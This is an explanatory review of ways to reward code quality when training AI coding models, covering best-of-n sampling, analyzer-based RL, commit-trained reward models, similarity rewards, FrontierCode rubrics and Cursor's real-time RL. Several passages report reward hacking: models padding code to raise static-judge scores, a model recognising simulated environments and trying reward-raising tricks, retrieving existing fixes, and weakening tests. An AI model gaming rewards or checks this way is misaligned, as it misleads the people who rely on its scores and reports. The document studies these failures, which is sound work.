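Many techniques for improving AI-written code ask the model several times but are compared with a single attempt, so some of the improvement may come from having more attempts. Best-of-*n* sampling is a fairer baseline. It draws *n* answers from a model and keeps the one a grader ranks highest, without further training.

Kadam tested ten techniques on four models with equal numbers of attempts. His version of best-of-*n* discarded programs that failed the example tests in the task and ranked the rest by analyzer warnings. It used an analyzer too, but only to choose among programs the model had already written.

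Two of the other techniques used analyzers more heavily. In the analyzer loop, the model received up to three warnings at a time and revised its program. It kept a revision only if the program still passed the example tests and had fewer warnings. The other technique was modeled on REAL and used GRPO to reward programs that passed the tests without any warnings. Kadam could train only two of the four models, both versions of Google's Gemma 4. These are the results for the 31B version:

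| Method | Analyzer issues per 1,000 lines | Language-model judge's rating (1 to 5) | Correct and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 26.5 | 3.74 | 49.5% |
| Best of four | 19.2 | 4.48 | 55.4% |
| Analyzer loop | 10.2 | 3.94 | 56.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, then best of four | 12.9 | 4.51 | 56.2% |

Compared with a single attempt, reinforcement learning halved the number of issues and raised the judge's rating by 0.77 points. Best-of-four sampling raised the rating by almost as much, 0.74 points, without any training.

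The pattern was similar on the other models. Kadam used four measures that don't depend on the analyzers' warnings: cognitive complexity, the judge's rating and two security benchmarks that run the code. On these measures, Kadam compared best-of-four with techniques based on quality instructions, planning, self-criticism, a second model as reviewer or retrieved examples. Best-of-four matched or beat each technique in at least 13 of 16 comparisons.

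The analyzer loop left 7.5 to 10.5 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than best-of-four on every model. The judge rated the loop's code below best-of-four's, but above a single attempt's on three of the four models, so the loop didn't necessarily make the code worse. Kadam and a colleague also rated a sample of programs without knowing which technique had produced them. On average, they rated the loop's programs 0.14 points below best-of-four's, within the error margin of 0.26.

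The gains from reinforcement learning also appeared mainly in the analyzers' issue counts. On the two Gemma models, combining it with best-of-four left 6.3 and 6.7 fewer issues per 1,000 lines than best-of-four alone. On the four independent measures, seven of the eight differences were within the error margin. In the eighth, the judge rated the smaller Gemma's code 0.17 points higher with reinforcement learning.

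Reinforcement learning may also have made the model's code less correct. The trained 31B model passed 88.3% of HumanEval+, an old set of programming exercises, while the original passed 96.1% in a single attempt. There was no such drop on programming contests held after the model's training data ended. The original model may have memorized solutions to the old exercises, or its score may have been so high that it had more room to fall than to rise. Kadam's data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

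Kadam also compared 66 published techniques on the 31B model. Only one, a self-revision method called CodeChain, beat best-of-*n* on its main target by more than the error margin, and 22 did worse by more than the margin. Chance alone would produce about two such wins in 66 comparisons. REAL did not beat best-of-*n* by more than the margin.

This comparison disadvantaged trained models more than other techniques, because best-of-*n* made about four attempts per task, while most of the trained models made one. Against best-of-two, three of the ten training techniques did better on all of their target measures, though these differences may be due to chance. Most of the 66 techniques also improved on a single attempt, 51 of them on every target measure, so they may still be useful to someone who can make only one attempt per task.

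### The need for an independent measure

Kadam rated 440 programs for readability and maintainability. His ratings had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of issues the analyzer found, so programs with fewer issues usually got higher ratings. The analyzer loop removed many more issues than best-of-four, but its programs did not get higher ratings.

Both results can be true, because a correlation across many programs doesn't show what happens when a model removes the warnings from one of them. Carelessly written code tends to have many faults of all kinds, so warnings are a good sign of faults the analyzer can't detect. Suppose a program has ten faults and the analyzer can detect four. If a model fixes those four, the analyzer's count falls to zero, but six faults remain. If it removes them by splitting a long function into badly named pieces, it may add two faults that the analyzer can't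 detect. The count still falls to zero, but eight faults remain.

An analyzer that supplies the reward can't also show how much the code has improved. Yao and colleagues used the same detectors for training and testing, so their results show that REAL teaches models to satisfy the detectors. Models trained with the detector also did better than models rewarded for passing security tests, but the detector did the scoring, which gave the models trained with it an advantage.

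In Kadam's comparison of published techniques, 23 of the 29 aimed at security triggered fewer detector warnings than best-of-*n* did, but only six produced a larger share of programs that both worked and passed security tests.

A different tool doesn't always give an independent measure. Kadam counted issues with the analyzer SonarQube, but SonarQube also took in reports from the analyzers that had guided the loop and the best-of-*n* ranking, so he relied more on measures that use none of those reports. Blind human judgments are another option, and they make Robeyns and Aitchison's result more convincing than REAL's.

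Robeyns and Aitchison's evaluators clearly preferred code from the quality-trained model, while Kadam's raters saw almost no benefit from reinforcement learning. Robeyns and Aitchison compared a 3B model with a copy trained without the quality score, whereas Kadam used much larger models and compared them with best-of-four sampling, which had already removed many of the problems. A reward for passing an analyzer may help a weak model considerably but a stronger one very little.

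### What small experiments can't show

Kadam's training runs were small, lasting between several hours and a few days. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Developers of leading models can train on far more tasks for much longer. More training might teach a model habits that improve code well beyond what the analyzer checks. It might also give the model more time to find ways to raise its analyzer score without improving the code, much as the Qwen team's unmonitored model began taking shortcuts late in training.

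The tasks were also mostly single functions. Kadam tested whether the techniques solved more tasks in whole projects, but not whether they made projects easier to maintain. Type annotations and reuse of existing code are probably more useful in a large project than in a ten-line exercise, but none of these rewards encouraged reuse.

Best-of-*n* with four answers also uses about four times as much compute on every task, whereas training is done only once. In a single attempt, the smaller Gemma trained with reinforcement learning had 20.2 issues per 1,000 lines, about the same as the untrained model's 20.7 with best-of-four. The trained 31B model had more issues than its untrained version with best-of-four, at 23.7 compared with 19.2. Training might therefore provide some of the benefit of sampling with a quarter of the compute per task, but these figures are based on the same kind of warnings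 used in the training reward.

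## Learning developers' preferences from merged code

When developers merge a change into a project, they show that they prefer the new code to the old. Researchers can turn these preferences into a reward without asking anyone to rate code. They can train a reward model on pairs of old and new code, or reward a coding model for writing something similar to the merged patch.

### From commits to preference pairs

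A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's files, with a short message describing them. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) used commits to train reward models that score code on five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and a combined criterion of readability and maintainability.

They collected about 28 million commits that each changed a single file, and then narrowed them down:

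- They kept commits from merged pull requests that nobody had later reverted, in projects with at least 15 stars on GitHub, five contributors and ten issues.
- They searched for commits that matched each criterion, using terms such as "dead code" and "long method" for readability, and trained classifiers on the results to find more.
- Several language models read the old code, the new code and the commit message. They rated from 1 to 5 how much the change improved the code on the criterion and whether it was specific to that criterion. The team dropped commits with mixed or unclear purposes.
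- A language model wrote a programming task that either version could plausibly answer.

The new version then counts as a better answer to that task than the old one. For example, if a commit replaced the cryptic delivery-fee function with the clear one, the two functions would form a readability pair.

Commits supplied 126,586 of the roughly 354,000 training pairs. The rest came from other collections, including contest solutions of different speeds, programs in which a language model had planted bugs, and fixes for security flaws. Few of these collections concern readability, so the models probably learned to judge it mostly from commits.

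### Training the reward model and choosing a criterion

The Themis models are versions of the language model Qwen3 with between 0.6 billion and 32 billion parameters. Paul and colleagues trained them first on about 110,000 general preferences, such as which of two answers is more helpful, and then on the code pairs. The model gives each answer a score *r*, and the training treats the difference between two scores as a prediction:

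probability that A is better than B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being the better one. A lead of 1 point raises that probability to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the model to give the better answer of each pair a higher probability. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 2 can't be interpreted on its own. The scores still work for GRPO because it compares each attempt with the group's average.

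Users choose a criterion by describing it in the model's instructions, so the same model can score a program once for correctness and again for readability. The description for readability includes clear names, consistent formatting, division into modules, and comments where necessary. In training, about 65% of the pairs came with a description of one criterion, 20% with descriptions of all the criteria, and 15% with none.

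### Accuracy on correctness and readability

Paul and colleagues also built a benchmark of 8,866 pairs in eight programming languages, using commits from different projects and a later period than the training commits. A reward model's accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which it scores the better version higher, so guessing would average 50%.

The table compares the smallest and largest Themis models with four existing ones. AceCodeRM and CodeScaler learned mainly from test results, while Nemotron and Athene are general-purpose reward models.

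| Reward model | Correctness | Speed | Memory use | Readability and maintainability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM 32B | 73.7% | 57.9% | 40.5% | 46.4% | 49.6% |
| CodeScaler 8B | 87.4% | 61.3% | 72.3% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Nemotron 70B | 88.8% | 61.3% | 66.4% | 65.8% | 73.3% |
| Athene 70B | 87.7% | 67.1% | 77.2% | 75.5% | 78.3% |
| Themis 0.6B | 77.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% | 78.8% | 87.7% |
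| Themis 32B | 94.3% | 85.0% | 95.2% | 87.6% | 94.6% |

Existing models did much worse on readability than on correctness. Athene had the highest readability score of any existing model, but that score was 12 points below its correctness score. Even the smallest Themis model did better on readability than Athene, which is more than a hundred times its size.

However, most of the correctness pairs come from programming exercises and contests, while most of the readability pairs come from commits, so a comparison using only commits is fairer. The last column shows a separate set of 128 readability pairs from NoFunEval, an older benchmark. For each of these pairs, the analyzer CodeQL had confirmed that the commit fixed a maintainability problem.

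| Reward model | Correctness, commits | Readability, commits | Readability, NoFunEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceCodeRM 32B | 43.2% | 47.9% | 29.7% |
| CodeScaler 8B | 75.9% | 75.0% | 57.0% |
| Nemotron 70B | 75.8% | 67.2% | 50.8% |
| Athene 70B | 79.9% | 77.5% | 53.9% |
| Themis 0.6B | 78.8% | 80.0% | 65.6% |
| Themis 32B | 93.2% | 90.2% | 59.4% |

On commits, the gap between correctness and readability nearly disappears for most of these models. Existing reward models seem to do poorly on real commits in general, and only Nemotron does much worse on readability than on correctness.

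The 32B Themis model's accuracy on readability falls from 90.2% on pairs from its own procedure to 59.4% on pairs from NoFunEval. With only 128 NoFunEval pairs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 68%. These pairs may simply be hard, since existing models also did little better than guessing. But Themis may also have learned what its own procedure labels as readable, which isn't quite the same as what makes code readable. The benchmark's overall readability score hides the drop because more than 90% of its readability pairs come from Themis's procedure.

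### Interference between criteria

A reward model that learns five criteria could become worse at each of them. To test this, Paul and colleagues trained copies of the 8B model on pairs for a single criterion:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on correctness | Accuracy on readability |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.3% | 62.3% |
| Readability only | 76.6% | 71.1% |
| All five criteria | 91.8% | 86.1% |

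The model trained on everything did best on both, so there is no sign of interference. It was also trained on far more pairs than the others, which may explain some of its advantage. A model made by combining the weights of the single-criterion models did badly, scoring 62.4% on readability.

Naming only the relevant criterion in the instructions improved accuracy. On readability, accuracy was 86.1% with that criterion alone, 82.5% when the instructions listed all the criteria, and 82.1% for a model trained without instructions about criteria.

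These tests measure only how well the reward model chooses between finished programs. A coding model trained on several of the reward model's scores could still improve one quality at the expense of another.

### Misleading inputs

Liu and colleagues found that polished comments can hide faults from a reward model. Paul and colleagues tested Themis on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that other researchers had altered with tricks known to mislead automated judges. The 32B Themis model chose the correct program in 81% to 83% of the pairs, depending on the programming language. Nemotron did so in 56% to 63%, and the smallest Themis model did little better than guessing.

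Training on five criteria doesn't seem to be the reason for this robustness, because the 8B version of Themis did about as well as CodeScaler, which is the same size and specializes in correctness. All the pairs in this test also concerned correctness, so the test didn't measure whether a useless docstring or a pointless helper function would raise a program's readability score. A coding model would be likely to make such additions if readability were the reward.

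### What a merged commit reveals

Merged commits can reveal what economists call revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from people's choices. They are attractive evidence because the developers had to live with the result. But a merge shows only that the maintainers thought the project was better off with the change than without it. They did not compare it with other ways of making the same change. They also accepted the pull request as a whole, so a single commit may be an intermediate step that a later commit cleaned up. Reviewers also often miss faults.

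The new version may not be better on the criterion the pair is supposed to represent. A commit labeled "improve readability" might split one clear function into five confusing ones, and a maintainer might merge it because it also fixes a bug. Paul and colleagues tried to keep only single-purpose commits, but they acknowledge that other improvements often coincide with changes to what the code does.

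Although people chose to merge each change, language models judged that it improved readability. The models' prompts identified the newer version and included its author's description, with a warning that the description might be inaccurate. Evidence on how well language models judge readability is mixed. Kadam cites a study in which a language model's readability scores for Python code correlated at only 0.02 with human ratings. In his own evaluation, a much newer model's scores correlated at 0.79 with his ratings.

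Errors in these labels would also affect the benchmark, because its commit pairs come from the same procedure. If one label in ten were wrong, a perfect judge of readability would score 90%. A reward model could score higher only by learning some of the procedure's errors.

The choice of commits also limits what a reward model can learn:

- The newer version is always the better one, so the model may learn to recognize typical signs of newer code. If commits usually add checks, for instance, it may favor code with more checks even where they serve no purpose.
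- The commits include no changes that maintainers declined, but a reward for coding models needs to recognize patches like those METR's maintainers rejected.
- Each pair covers one file, without the rest of the project. The model can't tell whether a program duplicates a function that already exists elsewhere.
- The training commits date from before March 2019, and some conventions have changed since then.

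Training on commits from many projects limits the influence of any one maintainer's unusual preferences, but the model then learns the average preferences across those projects rather than the conventions of the project whose code it is scoring.

### Rewarding similarity to the merged patch

SWE-RL (2025) used merged code more directly, without a reward model. Each of its training tasks consisted of an issue, the relevant code and the patch that the project had merged. An answer in the wrong format received −1. Any other answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely its text matched the merged patch:

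similarity = 2 × *M* / *T*

*M* is the number of characters in matching stretches of text, and *T* is the total number of characters in both patches.

Because a coding model can't know exactly what the maintainers wrote, it gets the highest similarity reward over many tasks by writing what they would probably have written, including their usual kinds of names and comments and the amount of code they tend to change. The reward can therefore teach style along with substance. It also distinguishes between attempts when all of them pass or all fail the tests.

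But the reward can't tell which differences matter. Suppose the merged patch set the delivery fee with the first line below. The formula gives these scores when applied to that line alone:

| Line of code | Correct? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `fee = 0 if total >= 50 else 5` | Yes (merged version) | 1.00 |
| `fee = 0 if total > 50 else 5` | No, charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50 | 0.98 |
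| `fee = 5 if total < 50 else 0` | Yes | 0.88 |

The third line is correct and just as clear as the first, but it scores lower than the faulty second line. A patch that was better than the merged one would also lose reward for differing from it. A model that had memorized the merged patch would get full reward for reproducing it, including any faults.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared textual similarity between two patches with similarity in meaning, as scored by another language model, Kimi-Dev-72B. Training a 14B model on similarity in meaning made it better at repairing code than training it on textual similarity. Setting textual similarity scores below 0.5 to zero improved the results of training on them, because low scores were unreliable. The comparison measured only repair success. Rewarding similarity in meaning should penalize fewer valid alternatives, but it would probably also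 teach less style, since a tidy patch and a messy one can have the same meaning.

Similarity can also be one part of a larger reward. Ouyang and colleagues combine it with test results, static analysis, and checks that the answer contains code and that the code parses.

### No independent test in training yet

Paul and colleagues propose Themis as a reward for training coding models, but their experiments only test how well it judges existing programs. Nobody appears to have trained a coding model with a maintainability reward model of this kind and then measured the result independently. Kadam's review, which covers studies up to October 2026, found no well-documented example. The studies in the review that trained models to write more readable code used cleaned-up training data, language-model judges or analyzers instead. For security, however, Paul and colleagues cite a 2026 study that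 used a reward model for vulnerabilities in reinforcement learning.

A reward model that is accurate on existing pairs can still fail in training. Suppose 1% of a coding model's programs contain a kind of comment that raises the readability score without helping anyone. These comments would hardly affect the reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, but GRPO would reinforce them whenever they appeared, and they could become common. The reward model's scores would then rise even if the code became no easier to maintain.

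## Maintainers' standards written as a rubric

A reward model trained on merged code has to infer why maintainers preferred it. Maintainers can instead write their standards as a rubric, a list of criteria that a program, a person or a language model checks one at a time. A rubric takes a long time to write, but graders can use it on any number of attempts at the same task without further help from the maintainer.

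The most elaborate example for code is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the AI coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which appeared in June. More than 20 maintainers built 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. That is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

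For each task, a model receives a short description, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's general guidelines on testing and style. It doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out from the project what the maintainer would want.

### Six qualities and how to check them

| Quality | What the grader does | The patch meets the criterion if |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral correctness | Runs the maintainer's tests, which a language model may first adapt to the patch | All the tests pass |
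| Regression safety | Runs a command that checks whether existing features still work | The command reports no error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Runs the project's build, formatting and style checks | The checks report no error |
| Test correctness | Runs the model's own tests on the old code | The tests fail |
| Scope | Checks which files changed and by how much | The change stays within set limits |
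| Code quality | Has a language model review the change against written instructions | The language model's score reaches a threshold |

Running the model's own tests on the old code shows whether they can detect the problem. Suppose the old delivery-fee function wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly 50. A test with an order of 50 fails on the old code, as it should. If the model tests only an order of 80, its test passes on the old code, and the patch fails the criterion. The check is less informative when a task adds a new function, because any test that calls the function fails on the old code, whatever it checks. A grader also has to run the tests on the new code, because a test that always fails would otherwise meet the criterion.

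The scope check can specify which files a patch may change, and limit how many files and lines it changes and how much longer it makes the code. A language model can also check whether a change stays within one part of a file, such as a single function. Such limits discourage needless rewriting, but they can reject a good solution that is longer than the maintainer expected.

Adapting the tests helps when they require a particular function name, as in the Pylint task from SWE-bench Verified. Cognition's tool has a language model edit the tests or the program so that such details match, then runs the tests as usual. The language model may also weaken the tests, as sometimes happened when Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen them.

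Maintainers mark a criterion as blocking if they would refuse to merge a patch that fails it. Blocking criteria may concern correctness, speed or scope, while non-blocking criteria include style and readability. A patch scores zero if it fails any blocking criterion. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria that it meets. Unlike the yes-or-no verdicts in METR's merge study, this score can distinguish small faults from serious ones, but only if maintainers reserve the blocking label for serious faults.

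Cognition also had the maintainers test their own rubrics for errors. Each maintainer tried to pass their own task with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and Devin looked for other ways to cheat. The maintainer then wrote a valid but unusual solution to see whether the rubric would reject it, and four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores differed as intended. These checks would matter even more if the rubric were used as a training reward.

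### Two warnings with the same output

One task comes from jsonschema, a project written in C++. It asks for a function called `LOG_WARNING` that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and prints it to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. The model has to use this function for every warning in the project. Some warnings are several lines long, and the maintainer wants the whole message to go through the function, as in this shortened example:

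```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is the C++ name for standard error, so both versions print the same text to the same place. No test of the output can distinguish them. But a blocking criterion requires the first version, so Claude's patch scores zero.

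Lu and colleagues explain that the second version assumes `LOG_WARNING` and `std::cerr` will always be the same stream. If a developer later makes `LOG_WARNING` write to a file, the first version sends the whole message to the file, while the second sends the first line to the file and the other to the screen. Anyone can confirm this by making the change and running the program, so the fault is more than a matter of taste. Choosing single over double quotation marks usually doesn't affect what a program does.

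The maintainer still has to judge how likely such a change is and how much trouble it would cause. The criterion is sensible because putting all warnings in one function lets developers change them in one place. But the task requires warnings to always go to standard error, so they may never be moved to a file, and repairing the split messages would probably be quick. A different maintainer could reasonably have made the criterion non-blocking.

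The rejection also has a simpler justification. The task was to use the new function for every warning message, and the later lines are part of the message, so Claude's version was arguably incomplete.

### Scores from June to November 2026

In the first results, from June, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. On the hardest 50, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Newer models have since outscored all three, and Cognition has revised the benchmark twice.

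According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the first revision gave zero to attempts in which the model consulted a source containing the solution. Consulting such sources was a common problem on other benchmarks. Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, found that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the existing fix instead of working it out in 63% of its successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second revision in October. It draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blocking criteria. Compared with version 1.1, the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average. Every model in Cognition's comparison scored lower on it:

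| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

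In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in the paper's comparison. Since no attempt can score more than 100%, the model must have met all the blocking criteria in at least 49.1% of its attempts.

The lower scores on version 2.0 may reflect missed requirements rather than poor code quality, because Cognition put more emphasis on "thoroughness", meaning correctness requirements that the task implies but doesn't state. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both. A hidden test could check this. The overall score combines such requirements with style and design, so it doesn't show which of them a model failed.

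It is also unclear how well a human developer would score. METR compared its models with merged human patches, but Lu and colleagues report no human score. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in version 1.0. Cognition's audits often found edge cases that the merged changes had handled badly. Some merged changes might therefore fail a rubric meant to describe what maintainers would merge, and a score of 49% doesn't mean a model is half as good as a human contributor.

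### Cognition's interests and the 81% figure

Cognition has a commercial interest in these results because it trains the coding model SWE-2 and offers it in Devin. Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research and one of FrontierCode's authors, has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin, according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026). Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to keep them out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics. Epoch AI publishes FrontierCode scores too, but takes them from Cognition's leaderboard.

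The scores show no obvious favoritism. SWE-2 ranked third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0. Its score fell by 26.1 points, but Kimi K3, the model that Cognition trained further to make SWE-2, fell by 26.5. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions, so there is no sign that Cognition's training merely fitted the model to the older version.

Cognition doesn't appear to use the weighted rubric score to train SWE-2. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the reward as

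*R* = *S* − λ*C*

where *S* is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, *C* is the cost of the attempt and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Success could include more than passing tests, but the formula gives no extra credit for a successful patch that is also easy to read.

The launch announcement for FrontierCode uses 81% for two different claims. Lu and colleagues first say that the benchmark has an 81% lower rate of false positives, which are wrong solutions that the grader accepts, than SWE-bench Pro. Later they say that it makes 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". Misclassifications also include false negatives, which are correct solutions that the grader rejects.

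The difference could be large. Suppose a grader accepts 10 wrong solutions and rejects 20 correct ones. Reducing only the false positives by 81% would lower total errors from 30 to about 22, a reduction of 27%. For both claims to hold on the same set of solutions, false negatives would also have to fall by 81%, which would be an unlikely coincidence. The figure is better read as a rough claim that FrontierCode makes fewer grading errors.

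Lu and colleagues define both kinds of error by whether a solution is correct, so even if one of the claims is exactly right, it doesn't show that the rubrics match maintainers' decisions about which patches to merge. A blind review by maintainers who hadn't written the rubrics would test this, but Lu and colleagues report none.

### Rubrics written by a language model

Training usually needs far more than 150 tasks. Yao and colleagues used 2,038 problems to train their models, and one person would need about 40 years to write rubrics for all of them at 40 hours each. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write rubrics instead, at an average cost of about 25 cents each. They work at Scale AI, which supplies training data.

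Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the issue, explored the project and wrote an average of more than 20 criteria per task. They covered whether the edits were small and in the right place, whether the patch met the issue's requirements, whether it avoided shortcuts such as weakening tests, and whether the code was likely to run correctly. Each criterion had a weight of 1, 2 or 3. GPT-5 then read a patch and decided whether it met each criterion, without running any code:

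score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

A patch that meets criteria with weights of 3, 3 and 1 but fails one with a weight of 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78.

The researchers used these scores to choose the best of 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. Two versions of the language model Qwen3 wrote the patches. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's tests:

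| Way of choosing a patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by Claude | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct verdict on the patch | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written by Claude | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing patches by their rubric scores gave more than half of the improvement that perfect selection would have. Across all of Qwen3-32B's patches, the scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the test results, meaning that a random passing patch scores higher than a random failing one about 89% of the time.

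These results show that a rubric can predict whether a patch passes the tests, which is useful where tests are missing or take a lot of time or compute to run. Cases where the rubric and the tests disagree are more informative about whether the rubric selects code that is easier to maintain, which these results don't show.

In one such case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when users saved certain figures because some code expected a renderer, the component that draws the figure, but received nothing. Qwen3-32B's patch returned an empty box whenever the renderer was missing. The patch stopped the crash and passed every test, but it scored low on the rubric because it hid the missing renderer instead of supplying one.

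Raghavendra and colleagues examined disagreements like this on a sample of 100 tasks. Where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric, they classed 54% of the rubric's objections as useful. The most common useful objections were that the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case. The other 46% were of little use, often because a criterion demanded one particular fix or repeated another criterion. However, they used a model from the GPT-5 family to classify GPT-5's objections, and developers might have classified them differently.

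Most of the useful objections the researchers mention concern what the program does, so a better test could have caught the same problems. The evidence that these rubrics detect poor maintainability is weaker. Passing patches lost points for editing more than necessary, which maintainers also dislike. But human patches that the projects had merged also lost points, because the rubrics could be too specific about where to make a change. Human patches scored 0.82 on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and 0.67 with those of the much weaker Qwen3-32B. Using these scores as rewards would penalize a model for some choices that maintainers had accepted.

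Letting the rubric writer explore the project seems to help. *Agentic Rubrics* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives an example from the web framework Django. A rubric writer with access to the project can name the file to change, the function whose interface must stay the same and the special case to handle, while one without access can only ask for a patch that touches "the right code path". Removing access lowered the results by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B's patches and by 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder's, though the second difference could be due to chance.

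The grading was also consistent. When GPT-5 graded 100 of Claude's criteria five times each, its answer changed on only two. Consistency reduces random noise in the scores, but not systematic mistakes. Raghavendra and colleagues used the rubrics only to choose among finished patches. They left reinforcement learning to future work and named reward hacking as one of its likely problems.

### Longer code for a static judge

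The Qwen team did use rubrics in reinforcement learning, for a model that builds web pages. As the team explains in *The Verification Horizon*, a page can run without errors and still look bad or have buttons that do nothing. The team first built a static judge, a language model that checks screenshots and source code against a checklist. The checklists averaged about 26 items. Of these, 38% concerned functionality, and most of the rest concerned content, appearance, layout and ease of use.

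The team compared the judge with people on 671 tasks and eight models. The judge ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.91 depending on the language model used as judge. But when comparing individual results from two models, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. If ties count as a third possible verdict, guessing would agree with people about a third of the time.

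Both results are possible because a ranking averages over hundreds of tasks, so many individual errors cancel out. GRPO compares attempts at a single task, so far fewer errors cancel out. A judge accurate enough to rank models on a benchmark may therefore be a poor source of rewards.

When the team trained models with static judges, the models learned to write increasingly long code, which raised their scores more than it improved the pages. The judges could read the code for a menu or an animation but couldn't check whether it worked, so they probably counted extra code as extra features.

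The team then built an interactive judge that uses the page. A language model plans actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A browser carries them out and records what happens, and another language model checks the recording and the source code against the rubric. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and the model being trained got higher test scores than with either of two static judges.

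The team also used the interactive judge to select training data. They had a model build four versions of each page, kept those the judge preferred and trained the model to imitate them. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. This is better evidence than a higher score from the judge itself, but the comparison is with the model before this training, so the increase doesn't show how much the choice of judge contributed.

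A grader can check a web page by using it because most of what makes a page good is visible to a visitor. Using the page doesn't reveal whether the code is maintainable, since a page with tangled code can respond perfectly to every click. A judge of readability has to read the source, so a model could still learn to earn a higher score with padding. FrontierCode's limits on the size of a change would stop only the most extreme padding.

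## Developers' reactions as a reward

People who program with an AI tool judge its code whenever they keep an edit, delete it, complain about it or paste in an error message. A company with many users can therefore collect far more judgments than maintainers could provide by writing rubrics. However, users react this way to get their own work done, and only incidentally grade the model.

Cursor trains Composer, the model it built for its coding tool, on developers' reactions as they use it. The Qwen team trained a model on recorded sessions between engineers and a coding assistant.

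### A new version every five hours

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe Cursor's training as a repeating cycle:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer.
2. The tool records how users respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training program uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights.
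4. Cursor runs the new version on its own tests, including CursorBench, a benchmark based on its engineers' coding sessions, in case the update has made something worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version replaces the old one.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Speed matters because it lets each update use reactions to the version it will change. Older reactions may be to mistakes the model no longer makes. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on older reactions would also make it easier to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

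Even fresh reactions are noisy, and the training needs large batches of them. One likely reason is that a user normally sees only one answer to each request, so there are no other attempts to compare it with, as there are in GRPO. A good reaction may just mean that the request was easy or the user undemanding.

Cursor also trains Composer in simulated programming sessions, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says the model sometimes recognizes a fake environment and tries tricks that raise its reward there. Training on real sessions removes the difference between training and use.

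Jackson and colleagues don't give a formula for the reward. But Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two ways Cursor measures reactions when it compares versions of the software around the model. One is the "Keep Rate", the share of the assistant's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. The other uses a language model to judge from users' replies whether they were satisfied. The assistant probably did its job if the user moves on to the next feature, but probably didn't if the user pastes in a stack trace, the report that a crashing program prints.

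The company has since renamed the tool Grok Build, as Bonifacic (2026) reported at the end of November in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

### Small gains in an A/B test

In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Jackson and colleagues report these changes from real-time training of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
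| Edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied reply | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

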